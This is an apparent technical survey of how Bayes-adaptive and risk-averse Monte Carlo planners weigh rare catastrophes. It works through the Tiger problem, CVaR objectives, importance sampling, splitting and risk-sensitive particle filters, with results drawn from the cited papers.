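Someone who calls a planner reckless may mean that it underweights a catastrophe, giving it less weight than its probability warrants. They may instead mean that the planner weights the catastrophe by its exact probability when it should give it more weight than that.

In the asymmetric Tiger problem, a planner that opens the right-hand door at the start fails to maximise expected value. After two observations suggesting that the door is safe, opening it does maximise expected value, even though a small risk remains. More simulations would prevent the early opening but not the later one, so a designer who objects to the later one has to change what the planner maximises.

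### An optimal way to go broke

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, ran BAMCP on a betting game in which the agent can lose all its money. This loss is too common and too small for the game to be the missing test of a rare catastrophe. The agent starts with 10 and plays six rounds, betting 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 each time if it has enough. It doesn't know its chance of winning, which has a prior mean of 10/11. Losses tend to come in runs under this prior, since the chance of losing the first bet is 9 per cent, but the chance of losing the second after losing the first is 55 per cent.

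In a second problem, a car crosses a network of four kinds of road without knowing how long each kind takes. It earns 80 for arriving, minus the travel time. BAMCP ran 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one. RA-BAMCP, the risk-averse version, ran the same number of simulations but maximised the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Each planner played 2,000 episodes.

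| Problem | Planner | Average return | Average of worst 20% | Average of worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | BAMCP | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 |
| Betting | RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 |
| Betting | RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 |
| Car | BAMCP | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| Car | RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Car | RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

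BAMCP's zero in the betting game is not a sampling failure. If all 100,000 simulations began with a bet, about 9,000 would lose that bet. By hand calculation, betting 10 in every round until the money runs out gives an average of 59.5, and smaller bets lower it. That policy loses everything in 11 per cent of games, so the worst 3 per cent of games average zero and the worst 20 per cent average about 18. BAMCP's results match all three figures within the margin of error, so it played about as well as an exact calculation would have.

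RA-BAMCP with α = 0.03 kept its 10 by hardly betting, which lowered its average return by 49 points. In the car problem, the same setting gained 18 points in the worst 3 per cent of journeys but lowered the average by nearly 21. We have no exact solution to the car problem for comparison, so some of BAMCP's bad journeys may be due to planning errors. But none of the other methods that Rigter and colleagues tested had a higher average than BAMCP.

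One of those methods underweighted the danger even though it also maximised the average of the worst 3 per cent of games, because it replaced the agent's belief with a single average game in which every bet loses with probability 1/11. The average game gives the right chance of losing one bet but greatly understates the chance of losing several. The chance of losing the first three bets is 3.5 per cent under the full belief and less than 0.1 per cent in the average game. The planner therefore took risks that looked negligible. Its worst 3 per cent of games averaged zero, and its overall average was only 15.72. In the car problem, the same method with α = 0.2 did no better in the worst fifth of journeys than BAMCP, which wasn't designed to protect them.

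### What CVaR asks for

RA-BAMCP's objective is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible outcome. Take the decision to open the right door in Tiger at the prior, with α = 0.1. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of the 1 per cent with a tiger and another 9 per cent that earn +10, so the CVaR is

(0.01 × (−10,000) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = −991

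There is a second way to define CVaR, known as its dual form. Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and return zᵢ, and an adversary may multiply each probability by a factor ξᵢ. Then

CVaR = min over ξ of Σᵢ pᵢ · ξᵢ · zᵢ, where 0 ≤ ξᵢ ≤ 1/α and Σᵢ pᵢ · ξᵢ = 1

The adversary can make bad outcomes up to 1/α times as likely, but it must make good outcomes less likely so that the probabilities still sum to 1. At α = 0.1, it can raise the tiger's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, which again gives −991.

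For the single decision to open the door, setting α to 0.1 lowers the break-even probability from about 0.001 to 0.0001. The agent would need three reassuring observations instead of two before opening had a positive value. At α = 0.01 it would need four. Multiplying the tiger's penalty by ten has almost exactly the same effect on this decision as setting α to 0.1, so a designer can often get similar caution by changing the rewards.

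### Zero times any factor is zero

Neither change helps if none of the planner's draws has the tiger on the right. Every sampled return for opening the right door is then +10, so a CVaR estimated from those draws is also +10, whether it averages the worst tenth of returns or the worst hundredth. The adversary can't change this by multiplying the tiger's share of the draws by ten or by a thousand, because that share is zero.

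With 32 draws from the prior, CVaR would not change any of the planner's decisions. A risk-averse planner and an ordinary one would both open the door if no draw contains a tiger, and stay away if at least one does.

CVaR can help when the planner has sampled the catastrophe too rarely. After one reassuring observation, an ordinary planner with a single tiger among its 2,000 draws still estimates a positive value for opening the door. Using CVaR at α = 0.1 lowers that estimate to −40, so only batches without a tiger still mislead the planner.

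When the tiger is missing from the samples, however, the estimate is much less accurate than an ordinary planner's. At the prior, with α = 0.01, the correct value is −10,000 because the tiger accounts for all of the worst 1%. An estimate of +10 is therefore wrong by 10,010.

### Adversaries inside the search

Some risk-averse planners do more than reweight a finished batch. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) describes Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), which treats planning as a game between an agent and an adversary. The agent begins with a finite list of models and a probability for each. The adversary changes those probabilities, within limits set by α, to make the agent's policy do as badly as possible. The agent improves its policy against the changed belief, the adversary responds, and both average their choices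 over many rounds. One version of the algorithm provably converges to the best risk-averse policy.

In each round, RAMCP simulates every model on the list once, instead of drawing models at random, and weights the results by the adversary's current probabilities. In Tiger, half of its simulations would have the tiger on the right, so it would not miss that hypothesis. This protection comes from looping over the models, so it would remain at α = 1, when the adversary can't change the probabilities and the planner maximises the ordinary average.

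The loop protects the agent only from hypotheses on the list. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) objects that RAMCP assumes a particular parametric form for the uncertainty, which limits its use when the real dynamics don't fit that form. RAMCP may also fail to sample chance events within a listed model, such as an explosion that the model gives a probability of 1 per cent. The adversary can't raise that probability, because RAMCP averages over chance within each model before it applies the risk measure.

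Sharma and colleagues tested RAMCP on a simulated patient who might respond to three treatments in any of 15 ways. The most likely response pattern had a prior probability of 0.25, and the others had about 0.05 each. Maximising average reward gave the best results when the prior was right, but the results could get worse quickly when it was wrong. At α = 0.2 the results depended less on the prior but were worse when it was right. At α = 0.6 the planner gained some robustness for a small loss in average reward. All 15 patterns were common enough to sample easily, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong priors rather than rare hypotheses.

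RA-BAMCP gives its adversary a wider choice. The adversary can raise the probability of both bad models and bad events within a model. The factors by which it changes these probabilities multiply along each possible future, and their product can't exceed 1/α. At α = 0.03 the limit is about 33, so an adversary that makes a bad model 11 times as likely can make the bad events that follow at most about three times as likely.

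After each of the agent's actions in the search tree, the adversary changes the probabilities of the next states. The changed probabilities must still add up to one, so the planner needs the original ones, which are the posterior-weighted averages P⁺ from the BAMDP equation. BAMCP uses root sampling and never computes these averages. RA-BAMCP therefore has to drop root sampling and compute the posterior at every node. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out complex priors. In the car problem, RA-BAMCP took 256 seconds per episode to plan at α = 0.03, compared with 74 for BAMCP.

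The extra computation helps with rare events because RA-BAMCP draws next states from the changed probabilities. A state with a probability of 0.01 could come up in up to a third of the draws at α = 0.03. But the adversary starts with a random change and learns from the simulations which states are bad, so it may take a while to find the dangerous one. If an approximate belief no longer includes the catastrophe hypothesis, the hypothesis's consequences have zero probability under P⁺, and the adversary can't make them more likely.

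### More caution takes more samples

Only the worst fraction α of a batch counts towards an estimate of CVaR. At α = 0.1, a batch of 500 draws has 50 that matter, and at α = 0.01 it has five. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, work out how this affects a planner that applies CVaR again at every step. At each step it considers N possible next beliefs and averages only the worst fraction α of them. With high probability, the planner underestimates the expected trouble by no more than an amount proportional to

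(1/√(αN)) · Σₖ (D − k)/αᵏ, with k running from 0 to D − 1

where D is the number of steps ahead. (The full bound also contains the range of costs and a logarithm.) The powers of 1/α appear because an error at one step can grow by that factor at the step before it.

For three steps, the sum is 6 at α = 1 and 123 at α = 0.1. Including the square root, the bound is about 65 times larger at α = 0.1, and offsetting that would take roughly 4,200 times as many samples. For ten steps, the sum rises from 55 to over 1.2 billion. Bounds this large guarantee nothing, though they are worst-case bounds and actual errors may be far smaller.

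The same paper changes the exploration bonus in UCT, the ordinary tree search, because the original bonus relies on a bound for plain averages that doesn't hold for an average of the worst cases. The new bonus is larger when α is small, so the search tries each action more often before dropping it. The planners also don't use rollouts, because a single new return isn't enough to update a CVaR estimate.

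Pariente and Indelman modified POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, two planners for problems with continuous observations. With α = 0.1 and four seconds per step, the modified versions lowered the iterated CVaR of the cost by 17 and 37 per cent in LaserTag, a pursuit game, and by 35 and 51 per cent in LightDark, where a robot has to work out its position. Only the modified versions are designed to minimise this measure, so the reductions are not evidence that the originals underweight rare hypotheses. The measure also came from only five sampled beliefs per step. The worst tenth of five samples is the single worst one, and a belief with a probability of 0.01 would be among the five only about 5 per cent of the time.

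A later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026), avoids the compounding errors by applying CVaR only to the cost of the current step. The planner calculates an action's average cost over the worst fraction α of the states the agent might be in, then adds up these costs over time in the usual way. For a given set of particles, the bound on the search error doesn't depend on α.

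The particles still have to represent the true belief, though, and the number the theory requires grows roughly as 1/α², so going from α = 0.1 to 0.01 would take about 100 times as many. The experiments used 200 particles at α = 0.1, which Pariente and Indelman say is well below the requirement, and the planners still did well. But 13 per cent of the time, 200 particles drawn from the Tiger prior would include none with the tiger on the right, and the worst tenth of the particles would then look as safe as the rest.

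One of their test problems, a continuous version of LaserTag, separates the two complaints. Each step in a danger zone earns +10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. The average is exactly zero, so even a perfect expected-value planner would gain nothing on average by avoiding the zone. Ordinary POMCPOW spent about four steps there per episode, and the CVaR version spent 0.04. Anyone who thinks the ordinary planner behaved badly is therefore criticising its objective rather than its approximation.

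In the LightDark problem from the same paper, it is harder to tell whether the approximation or the objective is at fault. An obstacle takes away 400 points with probability 0.1, so a planner that maximises expected value should avoid one unless the detour loses at least about 40 points. Ordinary POMCPOW averaged 2.28 obstacle hits per run and the CVaR version averaged 0.45, and both always reached the goal. Some of that gap may come from planning errors that the CVaR objective happened to correct.

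The extra caution can also make the planner reach its goal less often. In a task where a robot has to push an object past an obstacle, the CVaR version of POMCPOW cut collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run but reached the goal in only 33 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for the ordinary version.

Pessimism about models can fade as the agent learns. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the posterior over models and prove that the resulting underestimate of a policy's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is now the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. Their learning method also draws more models from the posterior when the agent is more risk-averse. However, the proof relies on the posterior becoming close to a bell curve, so we can conclude little from it about a separate catastrophe hypothesis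 with a weight of 1 per cent. The proof also assumes that the agent keeps collecting data about the actions the policy takes. An agent that refuses a risky action collects no data about it and may stay pessimistic indefinitely.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that uses a worst-case rule instead of averaging over models. It ranks its models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected return across those models is highest. Because an agent following this rule would rarely explore, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human, when its own worst-case value is zero or the mentor seems likely to do much better.

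The agent ignores the least probable models, whose total weight is less than 1 − β. At the Tiger prior with β = 0.95, it considers only the model with the tiger on the left, which has a weight of 0.99. Unless it defers to its mentor, this "95 per cent pessimistic" agent immediately opens the right door, ignoring the 1 per cent chance that the tiger is there. With β = 0.99, it considers both models, and the 1 per cent hypothesis counts as much as the 99 per cent one.

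A Bayes-optimal agent has no such threshold. The pessimistic agent ignores a catastrophe just below the threshold, however large the loss, and treats one above it as if it were certain. It can also ignore a danger spread over many models. If 40 models, each with a weight of 0.001, predict a disaster and one harmless model has the remaining 0.96, an agent with β = 0.95 leaves out all 40. Only a model with a weight above 1 − β is sure to be included.

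With β close enough to one, the agent has a strong guarantee. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a model identical to the real environment except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, no observation can distinguish this model from the truth, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, c. As long as the agent's set includes the model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks its mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing the event on its own is at most

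(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The agent's models must be rich enough to detect the event, but the designer doesn't have to describe it or know that it would be bad.

Planning for the worst case makes an agent extremely cautious. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warns that it can sacrifice performance in most situations for the sake of a very unlikely one. Risk measures such as CVaR partly avoid this by accounting for how likely each outcome is.

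The guarantee also assumes that the agent can compute its posterior exactly, which is intractable for any rich set of models. Suppose w is 0.5, c is 0.01, and the designer wants the probability of causing the event to be at most 1 per cent. β must then be at least 0.99995, and models with a weight of little more than 0.00005 can matter. A planner sampling from the posterior would need about 92,000 draws for a 99 per cent chance of finding such a model.

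## How can a planner give rare catastrophes their due weight?

A planner needs 92,000 draws to find a model with a weight of 0.00005 only if it draws models in proportion to their probability. With importance sampling, it draws dangerous models more often and counts each of those draws for less, so it still maximises the ordinary average.

### Drawing the tiger more often

Suppose the planner wants the average of a return f(m) over models with probabilities p(m). It draws n models from a different distribution q and computes

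μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(mᵢ) · w(mᵢ), where w(m) = p(m) / q(m)

If q makes a model 60 times as likely as p does, each draw of that model gets a weight of 1/60. The estimate is right on average because q(m) · p(m)/q(m) = p(m). This only requires q to be above zero for every model that contributes to the average.

In the asymmetric Tiger problem, the planners that Luo and colleagues equipped with importance sampling drew the tiger on the right 60 per cent of the time. For the decision to open the right door at the prior, the calculation looks like this:

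| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Share of draws q | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weight p/q | 2.475 | 0.0167 |
| Reward for opening | +10 | −10,000 |
| Weighted reward | +24.75 | −166.67 |

The average is 0.4 × 24.75 − 0.6 × 166.67 = −90.1, the same as before, but the standard deviation of a single draw falls from about 996 to about 94. The number of draws needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so one draw from q adds as much precision as about 113 ordinary draws. The door looks harmless in 72.5 per cent of batches of 32 ordinary draws, whereas with 32 draws from q the estimate is positive less than once in 10 million batches.

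A second version of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It also works when the planner knows p only up to a constant factor, as is often the case with a complicated posterior. This normalised version is biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Luo and colleagues note that it often has the lower variance in practice. It doesn't have the lower variance for the decision in the table, where its standard deviation per draw is about 202 and its average estimate from 32 draws is about −98.

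A badly chosen q can make the estimate worse. Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. If a designer misjudged the danger and chose a q that put the tiger on the right in only one of every 10,000 draws, each such draw would have a weight of 100. The standard deviation would rise to about 10,000, and the planner would need about 100 times as many draws as with ordinary sampling.

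*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) limits this risk by mixing the original distribution p into q. If half the draws come from p, no weight can exceed 2. In Tiger, each draw from a half-and-half mixture of p and the 60 per cent distribution would still be worth about 40 ordinary draws.

### Which cases to draw most often

If the return under each model were known exactly, the best q for the unnormalised estimator would be proportional to |f(m)| · p(m). For opening the right-hand door, this q would draw the model with the tiger on the right 91 per cent of the time. When all returns have the same sign, this distribution eliminates sampling error. But finding it requires the average of |f|, which is as hard to compute as the expected return.

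A planner has a further difficulty, because it doesn't know the return under each hypothesis and has to estimate it by simulation. Luo and colleagues prove that the best distribution for evaluating one policy is then

q(s) ∝ b(s) · √(E[v|s]² + Var[v|s])

where b(s) is the belief in hidden state s and v is the policy's discounted return from that state. A state deserves more draws if its average return is far from zero or if its returns vary a lot.

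In Tiger, adding the variance term raises the share of draws with the tiger on the right from 13 per cent, based on average returns alone, to 60 per cent. Luo and colleagues learned q from runs in which the average return with the tiger on the right was only −65.84, because the agent usually listened first and seldom met the tiger. The variance of those returns was about 567,000, compared with 7 when the tiger was on the left.

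The formula contains the belief, so the extra sampling fades as the danger becomes less likely. These values apply the learned averages and variances to the updated beliefs:

| Reassuring observations | Probability of a tiger on the right | Share of draws | 32 ordinary draws miss it | 32 importance-sampled draws miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 72.5% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.00178 | 0.21 | 94.5% | 0.06% |
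| 2 | 0.00031 | 0.04 | 99.0% | 23% |

After two observations, opening the door is the right choice, so missing the tiger no longer does any harm. After one observation, opening is still a mistake, and importance sampling makes that mistake much less likely but doesn't rule it out. With 32 draws, the estimated reward for opening is positive about 17 per cent of the time, because a batch can contain some tigers but too few. With 500 draws, the standard error is below 2 points, small enough to distinguish the true value of −7.8 from zero.

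### Learning where the danger is

Luo and colleagues estimated the averages and variances from the 50,000 advance simulations, in which they ran ordinary DESPOT and recorded the return that followed each state. Large problems have too many states to estimate separately, so the designer describes each state by a few features, usually two to five, and states with similar features share one estimate. For the minefield, the features were the number of unreported mines and the distance to the nearest one.

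Learning from ordinary runs can miss the same events as ordinary planning. A hidden state with a one-in-100,000 probability would be absent from 61 per cent of such data sets. The planner would then have no record of the returns from that state, and would sample it as if it were ordinary unless its features resembled those of a known danger. A designer who can list the possible hidden states can avoid this by starting the same number of runs from each, because the formula needs only the average and variance of the returns within each state.

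The policy that generates the data matters too. Suppose it was so careful that it never met the tiger in 50,000 runs. The returns would look ordinary whichever side the tiger was on, the learned q would be close to the natural probabilities, and the planner could again overlook the tiger when it considered opening the door. Luo and colleagues prove that a distribution learned for one policy also suits another if the two have similar average returns and variances in every state. Opening the door at once fails that condition badly, because its squared average return with the tiger on the right is about 23,000 times that of the learning policy. (The learned distribution happens to work well for that decision anyway.)

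They also suggest learning the distribution in rounds, using each improved planner to collect data for the next round. This could help if the first planner was poor, but a better planner meets fewer disasters, so later data might contain less evidence of danger. Keeping the earlier data would reduce that risk.

Luo and colleagues chose the distribution for their autonomous vehicle by hand because they could not easily collect enough driving data. They examined near-collisions under ordinary DESPOT and found three main causes that it had failed to sample: pedestrians who suddenly changed their destination, distracted pedestrians who walked straight into the vehicle, and the vehicle failing to slow down several times in a row. They then made the planner sample these events more often.

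Engineers who test finished systems have developed more automatic methods. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train a sampling distribution on the failures found so far. At first there may be too few failures to train on, so the method starts with a looser definition of failure and tightens it as the samples get closer to failure. This works if near misses lead gradually to disasters. Tiger has no near misses to learn from, because every safe opening returns exactly +10. Corso and colleagues also train several distributions at once, because a single one may cover only one kind of failure.

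*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns which of its moves lead to failure. If failure is ten times as likely after a move as it is on average from the same position, the method makes that move about ten times as likely in simulation. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, it reached a stable estimate after about 550 episodes, compared with 19,300 for ordinary sampling. But both methods evaluate a fixed policy, while a planner compares many policies, each of which may have its own most dangerous cases.

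### Why weights can grow with depth

Luo and colleagues prove that DESPOT keeps its performance guarantee with importance sampling, but with the error term multiplied by the largest possible weight, W. If the planner changes the probabilities at every step, the weight of a simulation is a product of one ratio per step, so W can grow exponentially with depth. If the largest ratio at each step is 1.5, W is about 58 after ten steps and 3,300 after twenty. The number of scenarios would have to grow at least as fast as W to keep the main part of the error bound unchanged.

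W is never below 1, so the bound is never tighter than the one for ordinary DESPOT. The theorem shows that a guarantee still holds with importance sampling, but it gives no reason to expect an improvement. The reasons to expect one come from the variance calculation and the experiments.

The weights can grow large if the planner raises the probability of a catastrophe too far. Suppose a machine explodes with probability 0.001 at each step, and the planner raises this to 0.1 in its simulations. Only about one run in 194 then gets through 50 steps without an explosion, and each of those runs has a weight of about 185, so the estimate of the machine's ordinary earnings would depend on very few simulations. Raising the probability to only 0.01 makes this estimate much more reliable. No weight then exceeds 1.6, and about 40 per cent of runs still contain an explosion, compared with 5 per cent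 at the original probability.

Xu and colleagues set a minimum probability for each simulated move, which limits the weight at each step. But the weights multiply across steps, so a limit of 2 per step still allows a total weight of more than a million after twenty steps.

Because an unknown model never changes, it needs only one ratio. BAMCP could draw a model from q at the root, weight the whole simulation by p(m)/q(m), and draw every later event from that model as usual. (Luo and colleagues define W to include only the ratios for later steps, so a planner that also changes the root probabilities must multiply W by the root ratio.) In Tiger, the largest weight would be 2.475 at any depth.

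The lemma about root sampling would still hold, as long as the planner counts each simulation by its weight. If 1,000 simulations begin by listening and the tiger is on the right in 600 of them, the reassuring branch receives 90 draws with the tiger on the right and 340 with it on the left. The tiger is on the right in 21 per cent of these draws, but after weighting its share is 1.5 out of 843, or 0.00178, which is the exact posterior. With ordinary sampling, the branch would receive an average of only 1.5 draws with the tiger on the right.

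At each node, BAMCP would have to divide the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights, not by the number of visits. The 430 draws in the example have a total weight of 843, so dividing by 430 would nearly double every estimate at that node. The exploration bonus would also need adjusting, because the number of visits no longer measures how precise a weighted average is.

### Copying simulations that come close

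Kim and colleagues added splitting to tree search, which copies simulations that approach the danger without changing any probabilities. The designer sets a series of distances from the danger. When a simulation crosses one of them, the planner restarts several copies from that point, each with its own random events, and passes the average of their returns back up the tree.

Suppose an aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of coming within 500 feet of another, a one-in-ten chance of then coming within 200 feet, and a one-in-ten chance of then coming too close. A thousand ordinary simulations produce one such incident on average. If the planner splits each simulation into ten copies when it reaches each distance, it gets about 100 incidents, each given a hundredth of the weight. The extra work is modest because the copies begin partway through. In their rerouting test, Kim and colleagues used these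 two distances with two copies at each, and the running time changed by less than 10 per cent.

Splitting has no weights that can become very large, and the planner needs only a simulator that it can restart from an intermediate point. But the results are sensitive to the distances and the number of copies, which Kim and colleagues chose by trial. The method also requires the agent to approach danger gradually. In Tiger, the agent goes from safety to disaster in a single step, so it passes through no intermediate point where the planner could make copies. Splitting also can't create a dangerous model that no simulation has drawn at the root. It can help when the model is unknown if warnings come before the danger, because most simulations in which a warning light comes on will contain the dangerous model.

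### Evaluating each hypothesis separately

When there are only a few hypotheses, the planner can simulate a policy under each one separately instead of sampling hypotheses at random. The policy's overall value is the average of its values under each hypothesis, weighted by posterior probability. For opening the right door, one simulation per hypothesis gives the exact value, 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000 = −90.1.

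Plans with random observations still need repeated simulations. The careful plan from the single-round example (listen twice, then open the right door or leave) is worth +2.9. With 500 ordinary draws, the estimate of that value has a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too large to show whether the plan is better than leaving at once. Running about 385 of the 500 simulations with the tiger on the right and 115 with it on the left would reduce the standard error to 0.9.

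The planner has to evaluate the same policy under every model, as RAMCP does. Finding the best policy for each model separately would repeat the error of hindsight optimisation.

Kim and colleagues' mixture Thompson sampling also treats catastrophic losses separately, but it estimates their weight mainly from how often they have occurred in the search. A planner that knows the posterior can use the correct weight before simulating any catastrophe. Kim and colleagues also supplied the approximate size of the catastrophic loss in advance.

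Evaluating each hypothesis separately is impractical when there are many. A field of 100 cells, each of which may hold a mine, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps. The planner could sort the maps into two groups, with and without a mine in the next cell, and sample each group separately. It would then need the posterior weight of each group, and a new pair of groups whenever it evaluated a move to a different cell.

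### Keeping dangerous particles

These methods help only if the belief still contains the catastrophe hypothesis. Thrun, Langford and Verma apply the same idea to the belief itself in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*. Their filter keeps particles in proportion to posterior probability times risk, so an unlikely state that is dangerous to overlook gets more particles than its probability alone would give it.

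They define risk as the extra cost the robot can expect if it loses track of its true state. To calculate it, they add a variable to the planning problem that records whether the robot is tracking its state well. They assume the robot takes the best action if it is, and a mixture of random actions and the worst possible one if it isn't. The difference between the two expected costs is the state's risk.

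An ordinary set of 1,000 particles omits a catastrophe hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 37 per cent of the time. If the hypothesis's risk is 1,000 times that of the others, the risk-sensitive filter gives it about 500 particles, so random resampling is very unlikely to eliminate it. A Bayes-adaptive planner would then have to divide each particle's weight by its risk, or it would treat the catastrophe hypothesis as having a probability of about 0.5 instead of 0.001.

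Thrun and colleagues tested the risk-sensitive filter on data from a robot in a home for elderly people, where some areas were off limits because the robot might hurt someone. They made the robot lose track of its position and counted how often a simple planner, which acted on the most likely position, would break the safety limits. The planner averaged 96 violations with an ordinary filter and 57 with the risk-sensitive one. In a second test, a rover had to recognise rare wheel faults. The ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive one made almost none with 1,000. Thrun and colleagues note that the second test used simulated data and a cost function they tuned by hand.

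### Do people sample this way?

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu propose that people use a form of importance sampling to imagine what might happen. In their model, called utility-weighted sampling, the chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to its probability times how extreme its utility is. The person then averages the imagined outcomes using the normalised estimator.

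The paper's main example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, where surviving has a utility of +1 and dying −10⁹. Someone who imagined outcomes at their natural frequency would need 51 of them to refuse the game 99.99 per cent of the time, but with utility-weighted sampling they would need only one. Even 700,000 ordinary samples would miss an equally bad one-in-a-million disaster about half the time.

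This method biases estimates towards extreme outcomes. A person who imagines only death estimates the game at −10⁹, six times worse than its true average. Lieder and colleagues accept the bias because the estimate varies much less and leads to better decisions. The bias can also make an agent too careful. After two reassuring observations in Tiger, an agent that imagined a single outcome this way would refuse to open the door 24 per cent of the time, although opening it is correct.

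The ideal version, like the best distribution for a planner, requires knowing the answer in advance, because it depends on how far each outcome lies from the true average. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people substitute the average from similar past decisions. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018) add in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* that even the ideal version is best only for large samples, and they derive a rule for small samples that draws ordinary events somewhat more often. In Tiger, the difference between the two rules is negligible because both outcomes are at least 100 points from the average.

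The evidence about people is mixed. Lieder and colleagues asked participants how many American adults had experienced various events in a year, and found that they tended to overestimate the number more for more extreme events, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants also drew rare outcomes disproportionately often from skewed distributions, though the experiment didn't test whether high stakes were the reason.

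But Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, found that people still underweight rare losses when they learn about them from experience. Participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 40. The average loss was the same, but they took the gamble 79 per cent of the time. A comparison group, for whom the rare bad outcome was not extreme, gambled 91 per cent of the time. People therefore neglected the rare loss less when it was extreme, but they still neglected it. Mason and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that samples only three past outcomes and is slightly more likely to sample extreme ones. Without that bias towards extremes, a sample of three would miss a 10 per cent event 73 per cent of the time.

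### What the designer has to know

All of these methods need some description of a catastrophe. Corso and colleagues and Xu and colleagues start from a definition of failure, Kim and colleagues from a measure of distance to the danger, and Thrun and colleagues from a cost function. Luo and colleagues need features that separate dangerous states from safe ones. The designer may not need to know the cause, because a rule such as "sample more of whatever leads to a loss above 1,000" covers many causes. But the simulator must be able to produce the loss, and the reward function must record it.

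A planner that guesses wrong about which danger matters has fewer draws left for the others. Suppose it has 500 draws, uses half of them on a danger that turns out not to matter, and takes the rest from the natural distribution. It will then miss a different hypothesis whose probability is 0.01 in 8 per cent of batches, compared with 0.7 per cent if it had taken all 500 draws from the natural distribution.

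None of the methods can restore a hypothesis that is missing from the prior. Even if the planner simulated such a hypothesis in 60 per cent of its draws, the weight p/q would be zero each time and the plan would not change. To change the plan, the designer has to give the hypothesis a nonzero prior probability, and importance sampling can't determine what that probability should be.
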